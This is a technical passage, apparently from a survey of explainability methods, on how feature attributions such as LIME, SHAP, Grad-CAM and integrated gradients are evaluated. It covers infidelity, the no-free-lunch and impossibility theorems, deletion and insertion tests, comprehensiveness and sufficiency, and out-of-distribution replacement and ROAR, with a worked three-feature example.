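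A small study also tested infidelity with 16 people. Each input showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One model relied on the picture and another on the caption, and participants used attributions to judge which half the model had used. They were right 88% of the time with the infidelity-minimizing attribution, compared with 47% to 53% for plain gradients, smoothed gradients and integrated gradients. But the perturbation in this test removed one half of the input or the other, so it matched the question participants had to answer. The result supports infidelity when the evaluator knows the question in advance and can choose a perturbation to match it.

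Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation instead of a squared error. They fix the number of features to remove, $k$, draw random subsets $S$ of that size, and correlate the summed values with the drops:

$$\mu_F=\underset{|S|=k}{\mathrm{corr}}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f\big(x_{[S\to\bar x]}\big)\Big).$$

The subscript means that the features in $S$ take their replacement values $\bar x$. With two features removed, the actual drops in the table are 1, 0.4 and 0.4. The Shapley sums are 1, 0.9 and 0.9, which gives a correlation of +1 with the drops. Occlusion's sums are 0, 0.4 and 0.4, which gives −1. With one feature removed, the correlation is +1 for occlusion and −1 for the Shapley values. Real inputs have far more subsets and less extreme correlations, but the choice of $k$ matters there too.

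A perfect correlation is also a weaker result than zero infidelity. Multiplying all the values by ten doesn't change the correlation. Neither does adding the same amount to every value, because every subset has the same number of features. The attribution (0.1, 0.1, 0) therefore also scores +1 when two features are removed, although it gives C no importance.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity can rank two explanations in the opposite order from comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score drops when the selected features are removed, and sufficiency measures how far it drops when only those features are kept.

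### How LIME goes wrong

LIME can give misleading values even for a model that a linear function describes perfectly. One source of error is that LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different results. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), Zhang, Song and colleagues built a dataset with eight features and a known decision tree that divides the inputs into six regions, each with three features that determine the label. They trained a random forest on this data, ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region, and recorded the top three features each time.

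The features LIME selected varied from run to run. In several regions, LIME also favoured the features that separate the regions over the ones that determine the label inside them. This result alone could have been due to the forest, which need not have learned the rule behind its data. But for one of the points, sampling ten times closer to the input revealed the three locally relevant features, so the forest had evidently learned them and LIME's default sampling had missed them. The selection was stable for one newsgroup post about encryption, where Zhang and colleagues consistently got "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom".

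More copies reduce the noise. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* contains a proof that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, and its experiments with 5,000 copies came close to those values. The number needed can be enormous in principle. According to *GLIME* (2023), a sufficient number for $d$ features, to get within $\epsilon$ of the final coefficients with probability $1-\delta$, grows like

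$$\epsilon^{-2}\,d^5\,2^{4d}\,e^{4/\sigma^2}\log(4d/\delta).$$

Each extra feature multiplies the number of copies the formula gives by more than 16, and narrowing the kernel width $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 163,000. That number is certain to be enough, but fewer copies may do. The formula suggests why narrow kernels tend to make the explanation less stable.

No number of copies helps if the kernel width itself hides a feature. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied this on linear models, where the right answer is obvious. For tables, LIME cuts each feature's range into bins, four by default, and the surrogate sees only whether a copy falls into the same bin as the original. Garreau and von Luxburg analysed a slightly simplified version of the procedure, with copies drawn from a bell curve. If the model has slope $a_j$ for feature $j$, their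 formula for LIME's coefficient amounts to

$$\beta_j=a_j\,\big(m_j^{\text{in}}-m_j^{\text{out}}\big),$$

where $m_j^{\text{in}}$ is the weighted average value of the feature among copies inside the bin and $m_j^{\text{out}}$ is the average among copies outside it.

A feature that the model ignores has a slope of zero, so its coefficient is zero. But the bracket depends on the kernel width and can also be zero, so a feature that the model uses can get a coefficient of zero too. Garreau and von Luxburg took the model $10x_1-10x_2$ and added eight features that it ignores. At a kernel width of 1, LIME gave $x_1$ a coefficient of about 11.4 and $x_2$ about −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, it gave $x_2$ a coefficient of zero. The weighted average of $x_2$ was then the same inside the bin as outside, so the zero correctly shows that being in the bin doesn't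 matter on average. But a user who sees it will conclude that the model ignores $x_2$.

Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that the surrogate's prediction generally differs from the model's score at the input being explained, no matter how many copies LIME draws. *Looking Deeper* shows that binning also makes LIME give the same explanation, apart from noise, to all inputs in the same combination of bins, and that the explanation can change completely when a feature crosses into the next bin.

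Correlated features cause a different problem. LIME for tables samples each feature independently, so even strong correlations in the training data leave "no trace" in the copies, according to *Looking Deeper*. In a table of employees with columns for age and years of experience, LIME would query the model about 20-year-olds with 30 years of experience. The training data contained no such people, so training did not constrain the model's predictions for them, but LIME still includes those predictions in its fit.

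SHAP has the same problem when the software fills gaps as if the features were independent, rather than with values that are likely given the features still present. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only if the features are independent. Suppose a model returns A and ignores B, but A and B are always both on or both off, half the time each. For an input with both on, filling the gaps independently gives A a value of 0.5 and B a value of 0, but it runs the model on combinations that never occur. Filling them conditionally avoids those combinations but gives each feature 0.25, even though the model ignores B, because knowing B reveals A.

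Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that both methods can misreport how a model treats real inputs when the model behaves differently on unrealistic ones.

### Why no method fits best everywhere

Occlusion and the Shapley values would still disagree with better sampling. Han and colleagues show that eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, the plain gradient and integrated gradients, all fit a linear function to the model, but the methods differ in how they measure the error and in the neighbourhood they use, meaning the spread of altered inputs around the original.

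They then prove a "no free lunch theorem". Suppose that explanations must come from a class of simple functions, such as linear ones, and that every function in the class, even the best one, differs from the model by at least $d$ on some input. Then however well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$. This follows because the second neighbourhood can be chosen to contain an input where the explanation is off by at least $d$.

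In the three-feature model, $d$ is 0.25. Because of the "or" relation between A and B, every linear function is off by at least 0.25 on at least one of the eight inputs. Occlusion's values, with a constant of 1, match the model exactly on the full input and on the three inputs with one feature missing, but they are off by 1 when A and B are both missing. The equally weighted fit is never off by more than 0.25, but on the four inputs that occlusion matches exactly, its $R^2$ is about −1.1, which is worse than predicting their average score each time.

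The theorem doesn't rule out one explanation being right everywhere if the model belongs to the class of simple functions, since $d$ is then zero. It also matters little once someone has chosen a neighbourhood, because the best explanation is then the function that fits there. The neighbourhood where an explanation fails might contain only inputs that nobody cares about. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, which doesn't approximate the model in this sense.

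Han and colleagues saw the same pattern in a neural network trained to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country. They perturbed the features that each method ranked lowest and checked how little the prediction changed. When they set the features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and its smoothed version did best. A benchmark that uses only one of these perturbations will favour the methods that use the same kind of perturbation.

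Han and colleagues propose choosing explanation methods by whether they recover the weights of a linear model. With continuous features, gradients pass this test, while LIME, SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients fail because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. This seems too harsh. If a feature has a weight of 2 and a value of 3, the gradient of 2 correctly predicts the effect of raising the feature by one unit, and the 6 from occlusion correctly predicts the drop in output when the feature is set to zero. The rule is sound for users who want to know about small changes, but it is based on the assumption that this is what users want to know.

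### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reveal

Many users ask how a small change to the input would affect the model's output. A rejected applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether a mark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods cannot be relied on to answer such questions.

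The family consists of attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and the average reference score. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, every feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust their results.

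Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone running a statistical test. The user sees only the attribution and must decide between two hypotheses about the model near the input, such as whether the score rises or falls with a given feature. They judge the user's decision rule by how often it is right in the worst case, over all models that fit each hypothesis. For attribution methods that are both complete and linear, no rule can guarantee better results than random guessing.

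The theorem has two premises. The first is that the feature can vary over a range around its current value and that some reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine almost any behaviour near the input with almost any behaviour farther away, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

An example with one feature shows why this holds. Suppose the feature is 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, and the model's score is also 0 at the reference and 1 at the input. Completeness then requires the attribution to be 1. One model's score might rise steadily from 0 to 1 and keep rising beyond the input. Another's might climb to 1.5 when the feature is at 0.75, then fall, passing through 1 at the input. Raising the feature slightly above 1 would raise the first model's score and lower the second's.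 Both models get the same attribution because it measures the total change in score from the reference to the input, while the user is asking how the score changes near the input.

A positive importance value doesn't mean that increasing the feature will increase the model's score, and a value of zero doesn't mean that the score is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit.

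Bilodeau and colleagues show that the methods also fail on average, both for a random family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. This partly answers the objection that a worst-case theorem could depend on unusual models that never arise in practice. Even so, most attributions correctly describe a model known to be linear, and the plain gradient is reliable for very small changes, since that is what it measures. A user who can run the model can also change the feature, check the new score, and repeat, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once the user has a specific question. The theorem concerns changes within a range, not removal, so it doesn't contradict the Shapley values' correct prediction that removing A and B together lowers the score by 1 point.

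*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much an explanation narrows down the set of functions that the model could be. Common explanations are uninformative when the user assumes little or nothing about the model, but they become informative when the user can assume that it is simple or robust. In the one-feature example, if the user knew that the score only rose or only fell between 0 and 1, a positive attribution would show which.

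Even for simple models, importance values do not always predict the response. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes assigning values to groups instead of single features. In the three-feature model, a value of 1 for A and B jointly and 0.4 for C would correctly predict the effect of removing either group or both, but not the effect of removing only A.

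*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. The four-line core argument assumes only that there are equally good models that use the features differently. A faithful ranking would have to change from one of these models to the next, so it could not be stable.

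### Measurements on trained models

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested SHAP and LIME on sets of nearly equally accurate models. They trained 85 models on California house prices and 85 on wine quality, then kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, leaving 16 for housing and 27 for wine. Metamorphic testing checks whether expected relations between results hold, so it can be used when the correct result is unknown. For example, shifting the feature with the highest importance value should change the prediction more than shifting the one with the lowest by the same amount.

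| Check | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top feature fails to move the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Rank correlation of importance with effect | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Features with near-zero importance whose shift still matters | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Effects of the top two features out of proportion to their values | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

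Random attributions have a rank correlation of about zero, so the values from both methods do contain information about how the models respond. The order of the features is much more reliable than the size of the values, and both are less reliable on the wine data, whose eleven chemical measurements are correlated. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. The quality of explanations seemed to depend mainly on the dataset's complexity and the distribution of its features, and it did not consistently follow the models' accuracy.

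Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that not every violation in the table is an error by the explanation method. Interactions between features can make a low-ranked feature matter after a shift. With SHAP, violations can also have a simpler cause. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the weight times the feature's distance from its average, so a feature at its average gets zero even if its weight is large. Shifting that feature would still change the prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues describe this gap between attribution and the effect of small changes, and it probably explains some of the violations.

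When two models were compared, SHAP ranked a different feature first for each in 10% to 12% of pairs. In those pairs, each model should have been more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was, but this failed 76% of the time for housing and 66% for wine. Spieker and colleagues suspect that such differences often come from the explainer and not from the models. LIME almost always ranked the same feature first for every model, and the researchers leave open whether that feature really dominates or LIME makes different models look alike.

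Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method for SAE Features*, tested SHAP on internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small. A sparse autoencoder extracts these features by rewriting the activations of one layer as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. They trained small classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews using these features, and computed SHAP values for the classifiers. They then changed individual features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

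Across 116 features, the rank correlation between the size of the SHAP value and the size of the effect was 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. Both correlations were statistically significant but weak. The correlations for direction (whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful") were −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with one another much more closely, at 0.42 to 0.80, so their agreement was poor evidence that they described GPT-2 accurately.

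Averaging those SHAP values over many sentences accounts for some of the weakness. When Xie and Al-Moubayed used each sentence's own SHAP values, and counted only features active in that sentence, the correlation for direction with the linear classifier was 0.14, compared with −0.31 for the averaged values. They also edited sentences so that the cause of the change was known. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, the attributions scored 0.79 at identifying the features that had changed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the sentence's only sentiment word, the score was 0.52.

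An attribution can be perfectly faithful to a classifier and still predict poorly how the underlying language model responds, so the low correlations don't show that SHAP misdescribed the classifiers. Its values for the linear classifier were exact. The interventions measured effects on GPT-2's choice of words, and a classifier can learn to use a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses for that choice, or uses in the opposite direction.

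## Deleting and restoring the features ranked most important

Adding up importance values only makes sense if each value is an amount of the model's score, and in most networks Grad-CAM's values are not. But every attribution ranks the features. If the ranking is right, removing the top features should lower the score quickly, and restoring them to an empty input should raise it quickly. This test requires only the model and the ranking, so researchers can use it to compare Grad-CAM with LIME and SHAP.

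### Pixel flipping

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes an early version of the test. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a network's score back through its layers until each pixel has a share of it. The network classified handwritten digits in which white pixels had the value −1 and black pixels the value 1, so multiplying a pixel by −1 switched its color. Bach and colleagues flipped the pixels with the highest LRP values first, on 1,011 threes and 983 fours. The average score for the correct digit fell sharply, and the network began to classify the threes as eights. When they started with pixels whose LRP values were near zero, the score fell only slowly.

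Some of the highest values in the maps were on blank pixels. A 3 lacks the strokes that close the left side of an 8, so the empty space there is evidence for a 3. Flipping only these pixels also made the score fall fast. Bach and colleagues therefore did not grade the maps by how well they matched the digit's outline.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs. They ranked small regions of the image and replaced them one after another, most important first. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, the area over the perturbation curve is

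$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big)-f\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. It is the average drop in score along the way, so higher is better. The regions measured 9 by 9 pixels, and Samek and colleagues filled them with random values. They replaced 100 regions, or 15.7% of each image, in 5,040 images from each of three datasets.

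LRP, which several of the researchers had helped to develop, did best on all three datasets. The plain gradient did worst, and on one dataset its order was worse than a random one. An AOPC value is of little use in judging an explanation without a random baseline, because cluttered scenes contain evidence for the class almost everywhere. Removing any region in such scenes lowers the class score somewhat, so even a good ranking gains little over chance.

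### What Grad-CAM's correlation with occlusion supports

The Grad-CAM paper's comparison with occlusion maps also tests whether the methods rank parts of an image in the same order. Selvaraju and colleagues found a rank correlation with occlusion maps of 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a modified version of the plain gradient. Squaring 0.254 gives about 0.06, so the ranks in the Grad-CAM maps account for only about 6% of the variation in the occlusion maps' ranks.

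This result shows that, on average, Grad-CAM agrees with occlusion better than chance and better than guided backpropagation does. It doesn't show that the order of the regions in any one heatmap can be trusted, or how much of the disagreement comes from Grad-CAM. A correlation over the whole image counts the order of unimportant background patches as much as the order of important ones, and Grad-CAM's ReLU leaves many background patches tied at zero.

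Occlusion is also a questionable standard for judging other explanations. In the three-feature model, Shapley values and occlusion rank the features in opposite orders (a rank correlation of −1), although each order is right in one respect. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM agrees with occlusion more closely than the earlier methods do. They concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful, but their result supports that conclusion less directly.

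### Deletion and insertion

The most widely used versions of the removal test are the deletion and insertion scores of Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. For deletion, they set the pixels to zero in order of importance until the whole image is black, and plot the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the image and restore the original pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under its curve. If $h_i$ is the probability after $i$ of $n$ steps, joining the points with straight lines gives

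$$\text{area}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2}.$$

A good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Petsiuk and colleagues used the scores to test RISE, their own explanation method. RISE dims random parts of the image thousands of times, runs the network on each result, and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the probability high. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they obtained these scores:

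| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion with a sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE came first in every column, while LIME and Grad-CAM scored almost the same on deletion. But RISE builds its maps by darkening parts of the image and recording the probability, much as the deletion test does. Methods tend to do well on tests that change the input the same way they do, as Yeh and colleagues found with infidelity. RISE's lead on insertion is better evidence, because that test uses blur instead of darkening.

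A heatmap's shape also affects how it scores. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps do better on deletion, while spread-out maps do better on insertion, where they bring in more of the secondary evidence. The paper favours deletion because it starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) also favours deletion for this reason and adds that the first few steps largely determine both scores. This is a good reason to prefer deletion for finding out what the model's score depends on at the actual input, but a weaker one for finding out which parts of the image would be enough on their own.

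### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the usual tests select a set of words instead of working through the whole ranking. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, define two scores for a selected set $r$:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r).$$

Here $m(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class for the full text, $m(x\setminus r)$ is its probability without the selected words, and $m(r)$ is its probability with only those words. A good selection has high comprehensiveness, because the model misses the words when they are gone. It has low sufficiency, because the words alone are nearly enough. (The name is confusing, since a low number means that the words suffice.)

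An attribution gives every word a value, so the test needs a rule for how many words to select. DeYoung and colleagues offer two. The first selects as many words as people highlighted on average in that dataset. The second selects the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and averages the results, as in AOPC. The table shows these averages for film reviews and for e-SNLI, where a model judges how two sentences are logically related. "Attention" refers to the weights a network uses internally when it combines the words.

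| Source of the word values | Agreement with people, films | Comprehensiveness, films | Sufficiency, films | Comprehensiveness, e-SNLI | Sufficiency, e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On the film reviews, attention agreed best with the words that people had highlighted, but LIME did best on both tests of faithfulness, so the most plausible explanations were not the most faithful. LIME also clearly beat the random values on both datasets, whereas attention's words on e-SNLI were only slightly better than random ones by comprehensiveness and considerably worse by sufficiency.

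### Features that back each other up

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree even about a model as simple as the one with three features. Suppose that an explanation may select only one feature of the full input, which scores 1.4:

| Selected feature | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

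C scores better than A on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. B has the same scores as A. Both tests are correct about the model, but neither shows that A and B can substitute for each other, which is why the tests disagree.

This couldn't happen in a model that simply adds up its features. In the notation of the Shapley formula, where $v(S)$ is the score with only the features in $S$ present, the definitions give

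$$\text{comp}(S)+\text{suff}(S)=\big[v(F)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\big[v(F)+v(\varnothing)-v(S)-v(F\setminus S)\big].$$

The last bracket measures the interaction between the selected features and the rest. If it is zero for every set, the two scores always add up to the same total, so a selection that does better on one must do better on the other by the same amount. The bracket is zero for C, whose scores add up to 1.4. It is −1 for A, because B can earn the same point. If a model gave a point only when A and B were both present, the bracket for A would be +1, and A would look indispensable when deleted but useless when restored alone.

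Reporting both scores for the same selection, along with the score for an empty input, would therefore reveal some of the interactions in a model. Averages over a whole dataset can hide them, because positive and negative interactions cancel out.

Deletion and insertion run into the same difficulty. The table compares the Shapley order with the occlusion order, breaking the ties between A and B alphabetically, and adds a third possible order:

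| Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (Shapley) | 1.4, 1.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 1, 1, 1.4 | 0.90 |
| C, A, B (occlusion) | 1.4, 1, 1, 0 | 0.90 | 0, 0.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 0.83 |
| A, C, B | 1.4, 1.4, 1, 0 | 1.03 | 0, 1, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.03 |

The order A, C, B gives the best possible insertion score but the worst possible deletion score. Because B is a backup for A, removing B right after A lowers the model's score fastest, but restoring B right after A adds nothing, so C should come next on insertion. No single ranking is best on both tests, so an explanation method that achieves a perfect score on one may have to accept a worse score on the other.

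The result also depends on where the test stops. The Shapley order has the lower deletion area if the test deletes all three features, but the occlusion order does if the test stops after one or two. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most studies continue to the last pixel, while some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the image.

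Signs of the same conflict appear in trained networks. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, found that deletion and insertion gave contradictory results for the same attribution methods. In the insertion results of *Look at the Variance!*, occlusion scored below a random baseline in three of four comparisons, such as 0.154 against 0.233. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since occlusion assigns little importance to a region when other regions can substitute for it, and such regions are often the ones that would raise the score fastest if restored first. The low scores may also arise because an image with only a few restored patches is unlike anything in the training data. These results can't separate the two causes.

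### The same order from different maps

Deletion and insertion use an attribution only to decide the order in which pixels are removed or restored, so they ignore how much the pixels' values differ. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) rescaled a heatmap of a bird photograph without changing the order of its pixels. One version spread its colour over a wide area and another concentrated it on a small spot. The two have identical deletion and insertion scores, though a reader would probably draw different conclusions from them.

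In the three-feature model, (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) and (100, 100, 0.001) rank the features in the same order, so they get the same deletion and insertion scores. The second attribution makes C look almost irrelevant, although C contributes 0.4 of the 1.4. Deletion and insertion can't detect this error, however carefully the evaluator removes the features.

Gomez and colleagues propose correlating the value an explanation gives each region with the change in score when that region is deleted or restored. On the bird photographs, the correlation during deletion was 0.57 for RISE and 0.35 for Grad-CAM. During insertion, every explanation method they tested had a correlation slightly below zero. They don't take this as proof that the methods are bad, because the methods weren't designed to produce values that correlate with changes in score.

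The change at each step also depends on which features have already been deleted. Deleting A, B and C in that order from the three-feature model produces drops of 0, 1 and 0.4. The correlation between these drops and the Shapley values is only 0.11, because B's drop includes the whole point that the Shapley values divide between A and B. A low correlation can therefore mean that the values are wrong or that the features overlap.

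### Finding the dog without finding the husky

A heatmap can score well on a deletion test by covering the whole object. If it covers a husky, blacking out the top-ranked pixels removes the dog, and the probability of "husky" drops sharply. The probability of every other breed is likely to drop too, so the test doesn't show why the network chose "husky" over a similar breed. Samek and colleagues similarly noted that a heatmap highlighting all the ink in a handwritten 3 doesn't show why the digit isn't an 8 or a 9.

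Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the usual scores neglect comparisons between classes because they track the probability of only one class. To test a map meant to explain the choice between two classes, they remove the top-ranked regions in steps from 10% to 90% and track the difference between the two probabilities. They pair each predicted class with the next most likely class from the same group, such as another type of car.

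With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a version of SHAP adapted to compare classes scored 15.9 on this measure and integrated gradients scored 13.5 (higher is better). On ordinary deletion, where lower is better, integrated gradients were ahead, with 18.5 against SHAP's 20.3. Because Elisha and colleagues adapted some of the methods for the class comparison, the reversal may come from the new maps as well as the new measure. Either way, the deletion score for an ordinary map was a poor guide to which method would explain the choice between two similar classes.

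Even a map that separates the classes correctly shows only where a model looks, not what it perceives there, as Fel (2024) describes in *Sparks of Explainability*. Blacking out a husky's head removes its eye colour, markings and shape all at once, so a drop in the score doesn't show which of these the network was using.

### Removing the same amount

A comparison between methods is fair only if each removes the same amount at each step. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation*, a study of chest X-rays, the researchers set single pixels to zero when testing Grad-CAM but whole segments when testing LIME. A curve plotted against the number of steps would fall faster for LIME simply because each step erases more of the X-ray. Plotting the curve against the area removed avoids this problem.

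A subtler version affects tests of language models. Some of these don't cut the ranking at a fixed number of words but use the importance values as probabilities. If a word has the value 0.8, the test keeps it with a probability of 80% and otherwise replaces its numerical code with zeros. The advantage is that the size of the values now matters as well as their order. Zhao and Shan proposed two scores of this kind in 2024:

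$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\;\Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}.$$

Each $\Delta$ is the distance between the model's probabilities for the next word before and after the text is changed. $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ is measured on a text that tends to keep the important words, $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ on one that tends to lose them, and $\Delta_0$ on one with every word erased. Soft-NS corresponds to sufficiency and Soft-NC to comprehensiveness, but higher scores are better for both.

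Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method can raise its Soft-NS score just by assigning higher values, because more of the text is then kept. They tested this on film reviews with the language model Llama. Random values kept 80 words on average, while most of the real methods kept 17 to 21 and one kept 8. The random values had the second-highest Soft-NS score, 0.132, behind Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which scored 0.138 and kept 62 words.

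Their correction raises every value $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average of the new values equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi.$$

For example, the values 0.04 and 0.36 average 0.2. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ they become 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4, so the test keeps twice as many words without changing their ranking. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve.

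After the correction, random values had the worst Soft-NS scores on the film reviews for both Llama and a second model, Mistral, as a sensible test should show. But on the corrected Soft-NC scores, averaged over five datasets, random values still beat at least two of the real methods on each model. Most methods beat random values only when the target was above about 50%. Huang and Chan can't say whether the models need that much context to do the task at all or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

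Grad-ELLM had the highest average Soft-NC on both models, but on one of them its lead depends on a single dataset, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions. Soft-NC can exceed 1, and Grad-ELLM scored 2.40 on BoolQ, while most of the other scores in the comparison were below 0.8. Without BoolQ, its average falls from 0.92 to 0.55, and two older methods, one of them raw attention, score higher at 0.57.

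## What to put in place of a removed feature

In deletion, insertion and other removal tests, the evaluator replaces each removed feature with a value such as black, blur, noise or an average. A drop in the score is evidence that the removed features mattered only if it happened because the model lost information it was using. The score may also drop because the altered input is out-of-distribution, meaning so unlike the training data that the model's behaviour may be arbitrary.

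### Two reasons for a falling score

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images look unlike those it was trained on. They used ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

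Strange images can also push a network towards particular wrong answers. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and found that ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle". A photograph covered in black squares does resemble a crossword puzzle. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, the predictions were largely unrelated to its content.

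This bias affects both LIME, which removes patches to build its explanation, and the tests that check LIME. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, and the top patches for any two colours agreed little more than random selections would. They then removed the patches ranked highest by each of four explanations: LIME's explanations of that network, of a second copy trained from a different starting point, and of another kind of network, plus a random explanation. Removing the patches changed the prediction at about the same rate in all four cases. The test could not have shown a difference, so this result doesn't prove that LIME was no better than chance.

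The three-feature model shows how inputs that never occur can decide the result. Suppose that every training input contained A or B. Training then never constrained the scores for the two inputs with neither, so a second model could score 1.4 with C alone and 1 with nothing, instead of 0.4 and 0. The two models agree on every input that occurs in practice. But these are their deletion areas, where lower is better:

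| Order of deletion | Original model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (Shapley) | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| C, A, B (occlusion) | 0.90 | 1.07 |

The Shapley order scores better on the original model, but the occlusion order does on the second. Each result correctly describes how that model treats altered inputs, but someone who only cares about real inputs has no reason to prefer either order.

### Retraining on the altered data

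Hooker and colleagues propose a remedy called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The evaluator uses the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, then replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. The evaluator then trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. This network was trained on altered images, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the replaced pixels held useful information.

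They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the useless ones first. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but when they retrained the model, its accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all 12 useless features.

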